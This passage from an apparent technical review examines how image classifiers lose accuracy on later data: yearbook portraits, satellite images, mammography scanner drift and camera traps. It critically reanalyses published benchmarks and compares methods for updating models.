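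The closest thing to a test on recent material is LiveVQA, which Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025) present in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*. They collected pictures from news sites, YouTube and academic papers dated April 2024 to May 2025, and asked 17 models about them. In one group of questions, the model must name an object in a news picture. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data end in June 2024, answered 35.9% of these correctly without web access, 34.6% with text search and 50.0% with a tool that can search by image.

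It makes sense that text search fails, because someone who doesn't know an object's name has little to type into a search box. Image search avoids this problem, but the score then no longer measures what the model itself can recognize. On figures from recent academic papers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.4% without search and 36.1% with image search, presumably because the search led it to the papers themselves.

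The scores without search are hard to interpret as a measure of age. Fu and colleagues removed every question that at least two of four leading models could answer, which lowers the scores whatever the age of the material. Some pictures are older than the models' cutoffs, and a recent news picture can show an old object. Their main results also include no matching questions about earlier years, so the loss from age can't be calculated with the formula, which involves subtracting one score from another.

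Comparing models by release year is also inconclusive. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 unusual concepts, including 80 in a category for things affected by the passage of time. They count a concept as recognized if the similarity between picture and name exceeds a threshold that 95% of ordinary pictures stay below. Across all 560 concepts, the average recognition rate was 61.6% for models from 2021, 73.6% for 2022, 62.9% for 2023, 74.6% for 2024 and 72.5% for 2025.

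Luo and colleagues conclude that later models aren't necessarily better, which is true of the 37 models tested. However, the dip in 2023 comes mostly from two models trained on especially small datasets. Without them, the 2023 average would be 70.0%. The groups for 2021, 2024 and 2025 each contain versions of a single model family, so a difference between years may only be a difference between families. A model's release year is also not the year its training data end, and about half of the test pictures came from image generators, which have their own training cutoffs.

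A controlled test would be fairly easy to build. It could show a model photographs, all taken in the same month, of car generations launched up to two years before or after its cutoff, with web search switched off. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) finds new entries by comparing dated copies of Wikipedia, and the test could find new objects the same way. Someone would have to check the launch dates, because a new entry can describe an old thing.

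Asking whether two photographs show the same car would test recognition alone, whereas asking for the car's name would also test naming. Researchers should then run the same test on a second model with a later cutoff, since the newer cars might be harder to tell apart.

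## Do the most accurate models lose the most?

On American school portraits, the classifiers that were most accurate on portraits from their own period lost the most percentage points of accuracy on later ones. They were still the most accurate on the later portraits, and part of their larger loss comes from how the averages are calculated.

Portraits suit this question because the two labels, male and female, are the same in every year, so new classes can't explain any of the loss in accuracy.

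### A century of yearbooks

American high schools publish yearbooks with a portrait of each graduating student. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 949 scanned yearbooks and kept the 37,921 portraits in which the student faces the camera. The portraits date from 1905 to 2013, and 53.4% are of women. The team converted the pages to greyscale and aligned the faces, so colour and head position differ little between decades.

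A program first sorted the portraits into male and female, and paid online workers decided the difficult cases. Both sorted by appearance, so wrong labels are probably most common in years when boys and girls wore similar hairstyles. Yao and colleagues, who use the portraits in Wild-Time, also warn that a binary label excludes nonbinary people and may misgender transgender people.

Women's hairstyles changed from finger waves in the 1930s to the winged flip in the 1960s, perms in the 1980s and long straight hair in the 2000s. Smiles became broader over the century, apart from a dip between the 1950s and the 1960s, and women smiled more than men throughout. A classifier trained on portraits from the 1930s could learn to associate broad smiles with women, and it would then mislabel many smiling men from the 1990s. When Ginosar's team trained a network to guess the year from a female student's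 face and hair, half of its guesses were within four years of the correct year.

Ginosar and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost 50% by the end of the 1960s, and that the schools left out most African Americans until the middle of the century. So when a classifier loses accuracy on later portraits, the loss reflects changes in who was photographed as well as in how they dressed.

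Splitting the portraits at random may also make the loss look slightly larger. They come from 814 yearbooks, about eight for an average year, so a random split puts many portraits from the same book in both training and testing. Portraits from the same book share a photographer and a scanner, which may raise same-year accuracy. In their experiment on dating portraits, Ginosar's team guarded against this by keeping training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart. The studies of later-year loss don't describe any such precaution.

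### The split at 1970

In 2022, Yao and colleagues shrank the portraits to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a small convolutional network (CNN) on those from 1930 to 1970. A CNN slides small filters over a picture, which lets it detect a local pattern, such as the edge of a collar, wherever it occurs. The network correctly classified 98.0% of unseen portraits from the training years, but only 79.5% of those from 1971 to 2013. In the worst year its accuracy was 63.1%, not far above guessing.

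This drop of 18.5 points is close to the worst case for Yao and colleagues' method, because they tried splits that gave between 40% and 80% of the timeline to training and kept the one with the largest gap in accuracy. The figure is also imprecise, because later-year accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.2 points across three training runs from different random starting weights.

Accuracy didn't fall steadily after 1970 either. The classifiers did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, although the later portraits were ten years further from the training data. Accuracy can therefore drop less over a long gap than over a short one, either because an old fashion returns or because some years are easier for any classifier.

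Other researchers found much smaller losses on the same portraits. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a different set-up and reports 88.5% accuracy on later portraits with ordinary training, and 86.8% in the worst later period. Iovine and colleagues trained on one year at a time, and ordinary training gave 94.7% accuracy on portraits from the same year and 91.8% on later ones. They used the official Wild-Time code, which covers only the next ten years in tests of this kind, and that probably explains most of the difference. The loss on these portraits can be 3 points or 18, depending on the split and how many years ahead the test goes.

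### Twenty-one models on the same portraits

Holzinger and Colletti used the same set-up for every model, so their results can be compared. They divided the portraits into 104 single years and moved forward from 1905, training each model on all the years so far. They repeated this with five random seeds and averaged the results.

They trained twelve of the models from scratch, in four designs and three sizes, from 75,000 to 2.2 million weights. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the picture as one long row of numbers, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The CNN and the ResNet, a CNN with shortcuts between layers, detect local patterns. The vision transformer (ViT) splits the picture into patches and learns which patches to compare. The other nine models were frozen encoders with a linear probe, including CLIP, DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3.

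The table shows eleven of the 21. Same-year accuracy is the published later-year accuracy plus the published loss in accuracy, and the last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Same-year accuracy (%) | Later-year accuracy (%) | Later-year loss (points) | Above-chance accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68 |
| Medium CNN | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 67 |
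| Large ResNet | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 65 |
| Small CNN | 87.0 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 67 |
| Medium MLP | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 64 |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 69 |
| Medium ViT | 76.2 | 66.1 | 10.1 | 61 |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 61 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.8 | 56 |
| Small MLP | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 63 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50 |

Counted in points, the pattern is clear. The medium and large CNNs lost almost twice as much as the small MLP, and the nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models degrade fastest. (At one point in their text they give 62.3% as the small MLP's starting accuracy, but that is its later-year score.)

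### Allowing for lucky guesses

With two labels, guessing gives about 50%, so a model that starts at 69% has only 19 points to lose before it is useless. One way to allow for this is to suppose that a classifier recognizes a share k of the portraits and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2A − 1

By this formula, the large CNN recognizes 85% of portraits from the same year and 58% from later years, so it keeps 68% of its same-year rate. The small MLP drops from 39% to 25% and keeps 63%. The large CNN loses more percentage points only because it starts from a higher rate.

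The frozen encoders look worse on this measure. Eight of the nine keep between 50% and 61%, less than any CNN. DINOv3 keeps the smallest share of all 21 models, although Holzinger and Colletti describe it as the steadiest frozen encoder because it lost the fewest points. ConvNeXt, an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, is the exception and keeps the largest share.

Counting errors again gives the opposite answer. The large CNN's error rate nearly triples, from 7.3% to 21.0%, while the small MLP's rises by about a quarter, from 30.6% to 37.7%. The odds of a right answer fall by 70% for the large CNN and 27% for the small MLP, whereas for car classifiers they fell by similar amounts whatever the encoder. Which model ages fastest therefore depends on whether one cares about remaining skill or added errors.

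The disagreement hardly matters for choosing a model, because the top fourteen of the 21 models rank in the same order by same-year accuracy and by later-year accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti advise developers to consider how long a model must last before retraining, and not to choose by same-year accuracy alone. That would be good advice if a less accurate model eventually overtook a more accurate one, but the averages show no such case among the leading models.

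### Classifiers trained on almost nothing

Holzinger and Colletti do report such overtaking over long gaps. They plot each model's accuracy against the number of years since its training data ended. The CNNs and ResNets start with the highest accuracy and decline most steeply, and over the longest gaps the curves cross and every model ends up near 50%. A shortage of early portraits is a more likely cause than an early lead disappearing with age.

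The yearly counts in Wild-Time add up to 37,189 portraits from 1930 on, which leaves only 732 for the 25 years before. Only classifiers whose training data ended before 1930 can be tested across a gap of more than 84 years, so the far end of the curves comes entirely from classifiers trained on a few hundred portraits at most. The classifiers trained on 1905 alone scored between 45% and 51% on later years, about what guessing would produce. Their same-year scores come in steps of ten points, which is consistent with a test set of two portraits.

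These early classifiers also distort the averages, as the early CLIP models did in the tests by Garg and colleagues. In a year matrix with 104 rows, the 1905 classifier has one of the 104 same-year cells but 103 of the 5,356 later-year cells. The 20 rows from before 1930 make up 19% of the cells in the same-year average and 35% of those in the later-year average.

As an extreme example, suppose a model guesses at 50% in those 20 rows and scores 95% in every cell after that. Its accuracy doesn't decline with age, but its same-year average is 86.3% and its later-year average is 79.3%, an apparent loss of 7.0 points. A weaker model that reaches only 70% after 1930 has an apparent loss of 3.1 points. The better model seems to lose more than twice as much, although time has no effect on either. Real classifiers trained up to 1929 surely did better than guessing, so the distortion in the actual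 results is smaller, but in the same direction.

Looking at a single row avoids the problem, because the same classifier supplies both numbers. Holzinger and Colletti give these figures for a few training cutoffs, and 1944 is the most useful because the classifiers had by then seen several thousand portraits and still had 69 years ahead of them:

| Models trained up to 1944 | Same-year accuracy (%) | Later-year accuracy (%) | Later-year loss (points) |
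|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 98.2 | 82.0 | 16.2 |
| CNNs | 97.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 |
| ViTs | 91.0 | 70.7 | 20.3 |
| Frozen encoders | 88.6 | 67.2 | 21.4 |
| MLPs | 82.4 | 70.0 | 12.4 |

The frozen encoders lost the most percentage points, although they started well below the CNNs. CLIP fell from 94.3% to 69.9%, while the large ResNet fell from 98.4% to 82.9%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that frozen encoders trade some accuracy for stability. The only part of the original pattern that still held was that the MLPs lost the fewest points.

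The large pretrained encoders learned mostly from large colour photographs, but here they were given grey faces 32 pixels wide. A linear probe can only reweight the features the encoder already extracts, whereas the CNNs could adapt every layer to the portraits. We therefore can't conclude from this result that large pretrained encoders age badly in general.

### Do sharp cues go out of date first?

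Holzinger and Colletti attribute their result to the cues each design uses. A CNN's filters detect small, sharp details that separate men from women within a period. Those details raise its accuracy, but they are the most closely tied to the period, so they stop working when hairstyles and clothes change. An MLP relies on a blurrier overall impression, which is less useful in any one year but stays useful for longer.

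They support this with saliency maps, which show how strongly a classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel. For the large CNN trained up to 1950, the output responds most to pixels scattered over the cheeks and mouth. When training continues to 1970, these pixels become concentrated in two spots at the eyes. A ResNet changes in the same way, but its most influential pixels stay more spread out across the face. The large MLP responds to pixels all over the picture, including the background.

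The maps show that the CNN uses more local cues, but not that those cues age faster. The MLP in the maps is the large one, which lost 12.2 points, about as much as the small CNN (12.3). If relying on the whole picture protected a classifier from changing fashions, the large MLP should have lost much less. The medium MLP lost more than the small CNN, 12.7 points, despite starting from a lower accuracy.

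Changes in fashion also seem unlikely to ruin a cue in the eyes. Glasses and make-up change, but most of the changes that Ginosar and colleagues document are in hair and smiles. One might expect a classifier that has shifted from relying on the mouth to relying on the eyes to cope better as smiling becomes more common.

Size is also a problem for the explanation, and Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they can't fully separate its effect from that of design. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet each lost less than the larger versions of the same design. At just under 100,000 weights, the CNN lost 5.2 points more than the MLP, but at 2.1 million weights the difference was only 1.5 points. The losses of 13.9 and 7.1 points came from models of different sizes, a medium CNN and a small MLP that had learned little to begin with.

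A better test would hide parts of the later portraits. If covering the eyes brought the CNN's accuracy on 1990s portraits closer to the MLP's, its local cues would still be helping it decades later. If covering them raised its accuracy, those cues would have become misleading, as Holzinger and Colletti suppose. They call their analysis descriptive and leave the search for the responsible cues to future work.

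### Harder portraits or older classifiers?

These losses compare accuracy on different portraits, so they may partly reflect how hard each year's portraits are to classify. The results for 1978 suggest that some years are much harder than others. Twenty of the 21 models did worse on portraits from 1978 than on portraits from 1944, even though they had far more training data by 1978. The large CNN's accuracy dropped from 97.1% to 85.9%. Eighteen of the 21 did better on the years after 1978 than on 1978 itself, so their later-year loss was negative.

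The likely reason is that many boys wore their hair long in the 1970s, which removed one of the easiest cues. This may also have made the labels less reliable.

Iovine and colleagues explain the losses on these portraits similarly. They plotted the portraits' embeddings in two dimensions and found separate clusters for men and women in 1955–1964, which overlapped more and more in later decades. But reducing hundreds of numbers to two can create overlap that isn't in the full embeddings. The trend also can't have continued through 2013, because the large CNN trained up to 2012 classified 98.2% of the 2013 portraits correctly.

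Yao and colleagues tested the rival explanation in 2022 and rejected it. They added portraits from all years to the training set and tested on 1971–2013 again, and accuracy rose to 94.6%. That is 15 points above the classifier trained only up to 1970 and about 3 points below the 98.0% on the early years. Most of the drop in Wild-Time therefore seems to come from age. (They report the gain as 12.6 points, from a starting accuracy of 82.0%, but this appears to be the score of a different training method.)

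The 94.6% may be a little too high. Yao and colleagues describe a training set with 90% of each year's portraits and a test set with all the later portraits, so most of the test portraits were also in the training set. If they trained for their usual 3,000 steps, the network was trained on each portrait only about three times and can't have memorized many. Even with this overlap, it scored just 78.6% in the worst year, so at least one year was hard for a classifier, whatever years it was trained on.

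The Temporal Adaptation Score, which Iovine and colleagues proposed in 2026, extends their ratio of old to retrained accuracy from a single test year to the next n years:

Score(t) = [A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)]

In the invented three-year matrix used earlier, the classifier trained on year 1 has accuracies of 70% and 60% on the next two years, while the retrained classifiers have 78% and 76%. Its score is the sum of its accuracies divided by the sum of theirs, which is 130 / 154, or 0.84.

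The score also implies that harder portraits account for about 13 of the 22 points in the drop from 99% to 77% around 1970, and the classifier's age for the other 9. If the later portraits had been as easy as the earlier ones, retrained classifiers would also have reached 99%, and the score would have been 77 / 99, or 78%. It was actually close to 90%, so the retrained classifiers averaged only about 77 / 0.90, or 86%. Iovine and colleagues accordingly blame the drop mainly on the data.

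But a retrained classifier's accuracy depends on the training method as well as on the portraits. The classifier in this example combined self-supervised features with a method for learning from a stream of data. With ordinary training, the lowest later-year accuracy for any starting year was 70.3%, and the lowest score was 73.1%. If both come from the same year, retraining would have reached about 96%, and nearly all of the loss would be due to age. Iovine and colleagues don't say which year it was. If it was also around 1970, the portraits that were hard for the classifier in this example were easy with ordinary training, so the difficulty was hardly in the portraits themselves.

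The score also fails to account for guessing. A classifier that flipped a coin would score 50 / 86, or 58%, on the portraits after 1970. The old classifier in the example is 27 points above chance and the retrained ones are 36 points above, so it keeps about three quarters of the skill that retraining would have given, rather than the nine tenths implied by the score.

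## Does the decline appear in satellite, medical and wildlife images?

Classifiers of satellite images also lose accuracy on images from later years, by about four percentage points in the main benchmark. For medical and wildlife images, the tests cover shorter periods or few cases. The declines there come mainly from hospitals replacing scanners and updating their software, and from month-to-month changes in which animals pass a camera, rather than from changes in how the objects look.

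Unlike the Flickr pictures of cars, satellite, X-ray and motion-triggered pictures don't depend on photographers' tastes, but the instrument that takes them can change. Accuracy can therefore drop because of changes in the world (a new style of shopping mall), the instrument (a new scanner) or the sampling (which places, patients or moments end up in the data).

### Satellite images

Functional Map of the World is a collection of high-resolution satellite images from more than 200 countries, each labeled with the use of the land or building it shows. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for testing classifiers on unfamiliar data, divides these images by date. It has 76,863 training images from 2002 to 2013, 11,327 test images from the same years and 22,108 test images from 2016 to 2018. The 62 classes, such as shopping mall and road bridge, are the same in both periods. All test images show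 places that are absent from the training set, so a classifier can't do well by memorizing particular places.

Yao and colleagues adapted this dataset for Wild-Time. With ordinary training, their network correctly classified 58.1% of images from the training years and 54.1% of later ones. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points, compared with 18.5 on the school portraits. It was higher on the test years closest to the training years, and was 46.0% in the worst year.

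It isn't clear how many years this loss covers. The main text describes training on 2002–2015 and testing on 2016 and 2017, but the appendix gives a different split. Yao and colleagues' formula weights all test years equally, so if there were only two and accuracy was 46.0% in one, it must have been 62.1% in the other, well above accuracy on the training years. With five test years, the other four would average a more plausible 56.1%. The gaps between training and test images therefore probably reach several years.

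The starting accuracy may also be too high. Yao and colleagues give the dataset's size as both 141,696 and 118,886 images. The difference is exactly the number of images from the training years that *WILDS* sets aside to show separate places. If Yao's team left these out and tested on a random tenth of the training images, some test images may show places the classifier had already learned, which would exaggerate the loss. The team also chose only datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially over time, so Wild-Time can't show how common such losses are.

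Iovine and colleagues built a year matrix from the same images and estimated how long a classifier stays usable. Their stability horizon ends when the ratio of old to retrained accuracy drops below a set threshold. It averaged 5.1 years with fine-tuning. A second horizon averaged 6.4 years across ten training years. Eight of the ten classifiers reached seven years, the longest interval tested, and the other two reached two and six years. The common limit of about six years that Iovine and colleagues infer from similar averages across training methods therefore mostly reflects the length of the test.

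Any of the three causes could explain these losses, since towns grow and building styles change, newer images tend to come from newer satellites, and the later test images show different places. Some studies report accuracy only for the world region where a classifier does worst. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), that figure reflects a shift across regions as well as across time, so it can't be used to measure the loss on later years alone.

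### Satellite specialists against generalist encoders

Recent comparisons of encoders for satellite images measure accuracy without separating earlier from later years. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) ranks 14 encoders on three datasets that none of them was pretrained on. The generalist DINOv3 came first, with an average rank of 2.4, just ahead of two encoders pretrained on satellite images, SatDINO (2.8) and RemoteCLIP (3.2). The weakest encoders also included both generalist and satellite-pretrained ones.

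The same work compares satellite encoders with generalist counterparts. One, Scale-MAE, beat its counterpart by 2.6 to 20.7 points, depending on the dataset, when a nearest-neighbour rule gave each image the label of the most similar stored images. With a linear probe, the difference shrank to between −2.2 and +4.7 points. The generalist encoder had apparently captured most of the useful information, but in a form that a simple head such as the nearest-neighbour rule couldn't use, as DINOv2 had with cars.

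A fair comparison on later years would need encoders that weren't trained on images from those years. SatDINO was pretrained on Functional Map of the World itself. Unless the later images were left out, the encoder has already been trained on images from the test period, though without labels.

Comparing scores across papers wouldn't work either. *SatDINO* (2025) lists two published results, 77.8% and 72.4%, for the same satellite encoder, SatMAE, after fine-tuning on this dataset. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the later-year loss in Wild-Time.

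In Wild-Time, two methods that learn from unlabeled satellite images, SimCLR and SwaV, both reached about 45% accuracy on later years, nine points below ordinary training. However, they had at most about 119,000 images to learn from, compared with the 1.9 million crops used to train the in-domain car encoder. It therefore remains unclear whether encoders pretrained on satellite images lose less accuracy over time than general-purpose ones.

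### When a scanner changes and the patients don't

Medical classifiers usually return a score, and the hospital calls a patient back if the score is above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. A new scanner can change both without making the classifier worse at telling the two groups apart.

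Suppose healthy patients score between 10 and 45, cancer patients score between 55 and 80, and anyone who scores above 50 is called back. A software update then sharpens every image and raises every score by 15. Every cancer patient still scores higher than every healthy one, but healthy patients who would have scored above 35 are now called back too. The usual summary measure, the AUC, would not reflect these extra callbacks. It is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so it stays at 1.

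In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-cancer classifier on three makes of scanner that it hadn't been trained on. Its AUC stayed similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on all three. On one scanner, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 64.8%. It rose to 82.6% when the team rescaled the scores to match the distribution on the original scanner, without using any new diagnoses. Rescaling keeps the patients in the same order, so the gain of about 18 points came from correcting a misplaced threshold. On the other two scanners, the average hardly changed because a gain in either sensitivity or specificity offset a loss in the other.

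Roschewitz and colleagues simulated changes over time rather than testing on images from later years. They mixed images from two scanners in changing proportions to imitate a hospital replacing its scanner, and sharpened images to imitate a software update. Similar shifts occur in practice. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening study in which an AI began to flag several times as many women for recall after a software upgrade, although people could hardly see any difference in the images.

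Mackenzie's team also had a way to hold the object fixed. Technicians regularly X-ray a block containing breast-like structures to check their machines. After one machine received new software and processing settings, its picture of the same block had visibly higher contrast, at nearly the same X-ray settings. No patient or tumour had changed, so the difference came from the machine. (The team didn't check whether pictures of real breasts changed in the same way.)

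Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found that a measurable shift in the images did not always come with worse performance.

Instruments of the same kind also don't all change at the same time. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines within about a year and found up to seven software versions on machines of the same model. They also followed 26 machines from one manufacturer between 2011 and 2024 and found two to six versions in use at the same time. Pictures from the same year can therefore differ more than pictures taken years apart.

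New software versions gradually replace old ones, and *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* warns that software versions may correlate with time. If a classifier does worse in 2020 than in 2015, the cause could be changes in the software, the patients or both. Pathologists can tell these causes apart because they keep their glass slides. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends processing some slides on both the old and the new system and comparing the results. Breast screening has no equally simple check because women can't have every mammogram taken twice.

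### When the patients or the disease change

A hospital's images can also change because its patients change, even if it keeps the same machines. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) uses about 90,000 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated July 2019 to July 2021. This period includes the first wave of COVID-19, a new disease that became common within weeks and could not have appeared in earlier training images.

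A familiar disease can also become more or less common, which is called label shift. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 90 of the ill and 180 of the healthy, so a third of the patients it flags are ill. If 400 are ill, it flags 360 of them and 120 of the healthy, so three quarters of the patients it flags are ill. Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 84%, although the classifier's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

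Tests on patients from another period at the same hospital have found little loss of accuracy so far, but they are few and mostly small. *Cardiac-CLIP* (2025) describes a model pretrained on three-dimensional heart scans. It did only marginally worse across five common conditions on scans from a different period at the same hospital. Two broader models for three-dimensional medical scans, M3DNet and CT-CLIP, did about as well as guessing even on scans from the original period. The heart model was far more accurate, but this doesn't show that it loses accuracy more slowly, because the broader models were already too close to chance to get much worse.

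A classifier that predicts whether an abdominal aortic aneurysm is about to rupture had an AUC of 0.898 on its development test and 0.880 on patients from another period. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* presents its results as evidence of robustness to time. But the two groups had only 30 and 33 patients, and the plausible range for the second AUC is 0.718 to 0.996. Specificity also dropped from 93.3% to 73.7%, with one false alarm among 15 patients without an impending rupture in the first group and five among 19 in the second. The drop could easily be due to chance, but a misplaced threshold would also produce it.

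A larger study of Google's breast-screening system did find such a problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first evaluates the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, where it detected more cancers than the first human reader. The system then ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, and the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. The number of sites had changed as well as the date, so the shift can't be attributed to time alone.

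### Camera traps at the same sites

Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. Researchers have usually trained classifiers on some locations and tested them on others, which measures the effect of a change of place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead followed 546 cameras and tested classifiers on the pictures each camera took next. They divided each camera's pictures into intervals of about 30 days, so most of their results concern months rather than years.

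Their classifiers all start from BioCLIP 2, an encoder that learned from biological images and text and can name over 800,000 species. Without any training on a site's own pictures, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras but only 50–80% at another 162. (These scores give every species equal weight.)

The cameras in this study stay in place, but their surroundings and the mix of animals change. To measure how much the mix changes, Jeon's team compared each species' share of the pictures in consecutive intervals and added up the differences. If deer go from 70% of the pictures to 40% and foxes from 30% to 60%, the sum is 0.6. At one example camera the sum averaged 0.77, which means about 39% of the pictures would have to show a different species to match the next interval's mix. At another it averaged 0.12, or about 6% of the pictures.

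Jeon and colleagues estimated how much these changes reduce accuracy on 20 cameras. A classifier trained on all earlier intervals scored 82.2% on the next one. A classifier trained on every interval, including the one under test, scored 90.4% on pictures it hadn't trained on. The researchers attribute the 8.2-point gap primarily to change between intervals. The gap probably overstates the effect of time, because the second classifier also had more training pictures. Extra pictures are especially important for rare species, since the two most common species account for about 71% of an average camera's pictures.

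In another experiment, closer to a later-year test, the team took eight cameras that had run for more than a year, stopped updating the classifier at different points and tested it on everything that followed. Classifiers averaged 73.1% when updates stopped after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. BioCLIP 2 without any site training scored 76.2%. A classifier adapted to a site's early pictures thus seems to have done slightly worse on later ones than a classifier never adapted to the site, though the test periods differed and there were only eight cameras.

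The classifiers whose training data ended later had more training pictures and a shorter gap between training and test pictures, so the rise from 73.1% to 82.7% doesn't prove that the earlier classifiers had gone out of date. Because the experiments over time all use BioCLIP 2, they can't show whether a general-purpose model such as CLIP would lose less accuracy.

### Where cars are unusual

Classifiers in all these domains rely partly on details that go with the right label only for a while, such as the sharpness of an X-ray or the vegetation behind a deer. The camera-trap and mammography results suggest that a classifier can become unreliable even if the things it has to recognize, such as lions or tumours, look the same as before. Natural things, which aren't redesigned the way products are, still lost the least accuracy in VCT-107.

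Car designs change in one direction. Citroën won't bring back the 2007 C3, so a classifier trained on that year's cars is unlikely to regain its accuracy. Seasons return, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a camera's pictures from the next month may resemble those from an earlier interval more than those from the latest one. A scanner update can cause a sudden problem that a new threshold largely fixes, but adjusting the threshold won't enable a classifier to recognize the third-generation C3.

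Carmakers also keep releasing models with new names. The satellite benchmark, by contrast, uses the same 62 classes every year, and Jeon's team assumed that the possible species at each site were known in advance. New diseases such as COVID-19 appear far less often than new car models.

It is less certain that classifiers lose accuracy faster on cars than on satellite images. The odds of a right answer fell by about 15% on later satellite images and by 30–37% on later cars, but the car figures average over gaps of up to 16 years, and the satellite classifier was trained on many years at once. In-domain pretraining worked well on cars, but there is no real equivalent of that result yet for satellite, medical or wildlife images, because none of those three has a direct comparison of in-domain and generalist encoders on the same later years.

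## Which updates restore accuracy, and what do they cost?

The most accurate classifiers on CaMiT kept an encoder from 2007 and updated only the head each year, which took three to five minutes per update. Training small LoRA matrices on each year's labels also helped a lot and took 0.3 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Retraining the whole encoder took 18 GPU hours and helped much less. All these updates need recent pictures, so they can restore accuracy only after the cars have changed.

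### Training methods meant to make updates unnecessary

Some researchers have tried to train a classifier once so that it stays accurate for longer. In 2022, Yao and colleagues compared 13 training methods on Wild-Time, including ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all training pictures regardless of year.

Invariant learning instead looks for cues that work equally well in every period. The years have no natural boundaries, so the team slid a window along the timeline and treated the pictures in each window as a separate group. CORAL makes the statistics of the groups' embeddings more similar, while GroupDRO focuses training on the groups with the most errors. Continual-learning methods train the network on the years in order, and most are also designed to preserve what it learned earlier. SWA, a form of ensemble learning, averages the network's weights from several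 points in training.

These are the accuracies on later years for some of the methods, in per cent:

| Method | School portraits | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.5 | 54.1 |
| SWA (weight averaging) | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| LISA (invariant learning) | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| CORAL (invariant learning) | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| GroupDRO (invariant learning) | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning in order of years (continual learning) | 82.0 | 44.3 |
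| SimCLR (self-supervised learning) | 78.6 | 44.8 |

No method did consistently better than ordinary training. SWA led by almost five points on the portraits, but ordinary training varied so much between runs that the lead could be due to chance. The lead also disappeared when Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) tested the networks that Yao's team had released. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, they report 79.8% for SWA and 80.9% for ordinary training.

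Invariant learning may have failed because a cue can work for decades and then stop working. Hair length, for example, was probably a stable cue in most of the training years but became much less reliable in the 1970s, when the test period begins.

### Predicting the next change

A more ambitious approach, temporal domain generalization, is to predict how the data will change. *FreKoo++* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task: making a model work on the next period without any data from it, and producing suitable model weights for any chosen future date. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) poses the similar problem of estimating a large text model's future weights from its weights after each past period.

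The simplest way to do this would be to continue a straight line. If the average embedding of the Citroën C3 pointed at 16, 18 and 20 degrees in three successive years, a straight line would put it at 22 degrees the following year. But in the invented example from the start, the third-generation C3 pointed at 45 degrees, and nothing in the earlier pictures would have shown that.

Prediction can work well when the change follows a rule. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a method called LoTiC on pictures of digits that rotate by 18 degrees from one period to the next. LoTiC learns from the first 15 periods and then classifies digits from the last five, where it made less than half as many errors as the best competing method. The paper points out that real benchmarks usually have no such known path. The design of a car's next front end depends on the manufacturer's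 decisions, so good results on rotating digits are weak evidence that the method would work on cars.

The task definition in *FreKoo++* also assumes that all periods share the same labels. Even a method that solved this task perfectly could not identify a Kia Stinger if its labels dated from before the car's launch.

### Giving some years more weight

Jeong and colleagues ask how much each past year should count in training. They assume that many small, unpredictable changes remain after accounting for the predictable trends, and they don't try to predict the direction of change.

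In their model, every kind of picture has a random weight W in each year, which shows whether that kind is more or less common than usual. Neighbouring years tend to have similar weights. Let β₁ be the share of training that goes to the latest year, β₂ the share for the year before, and so on, with all shares adding up to 1. The expected extra error on next year's pictures is then proportional to

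E[(W_next − β₁W₁ − β₂W₂ − …)²] + β₁²r₁ + β₂²r₂ + …

where W₁ is the weight in the latest year and r₁ is the number of kinds divided by the number of pictures from that year. The squared difference is large when training relies on years that don't resemble the next one. The remaining terms are large when training relies heavily on a year with few pictures.

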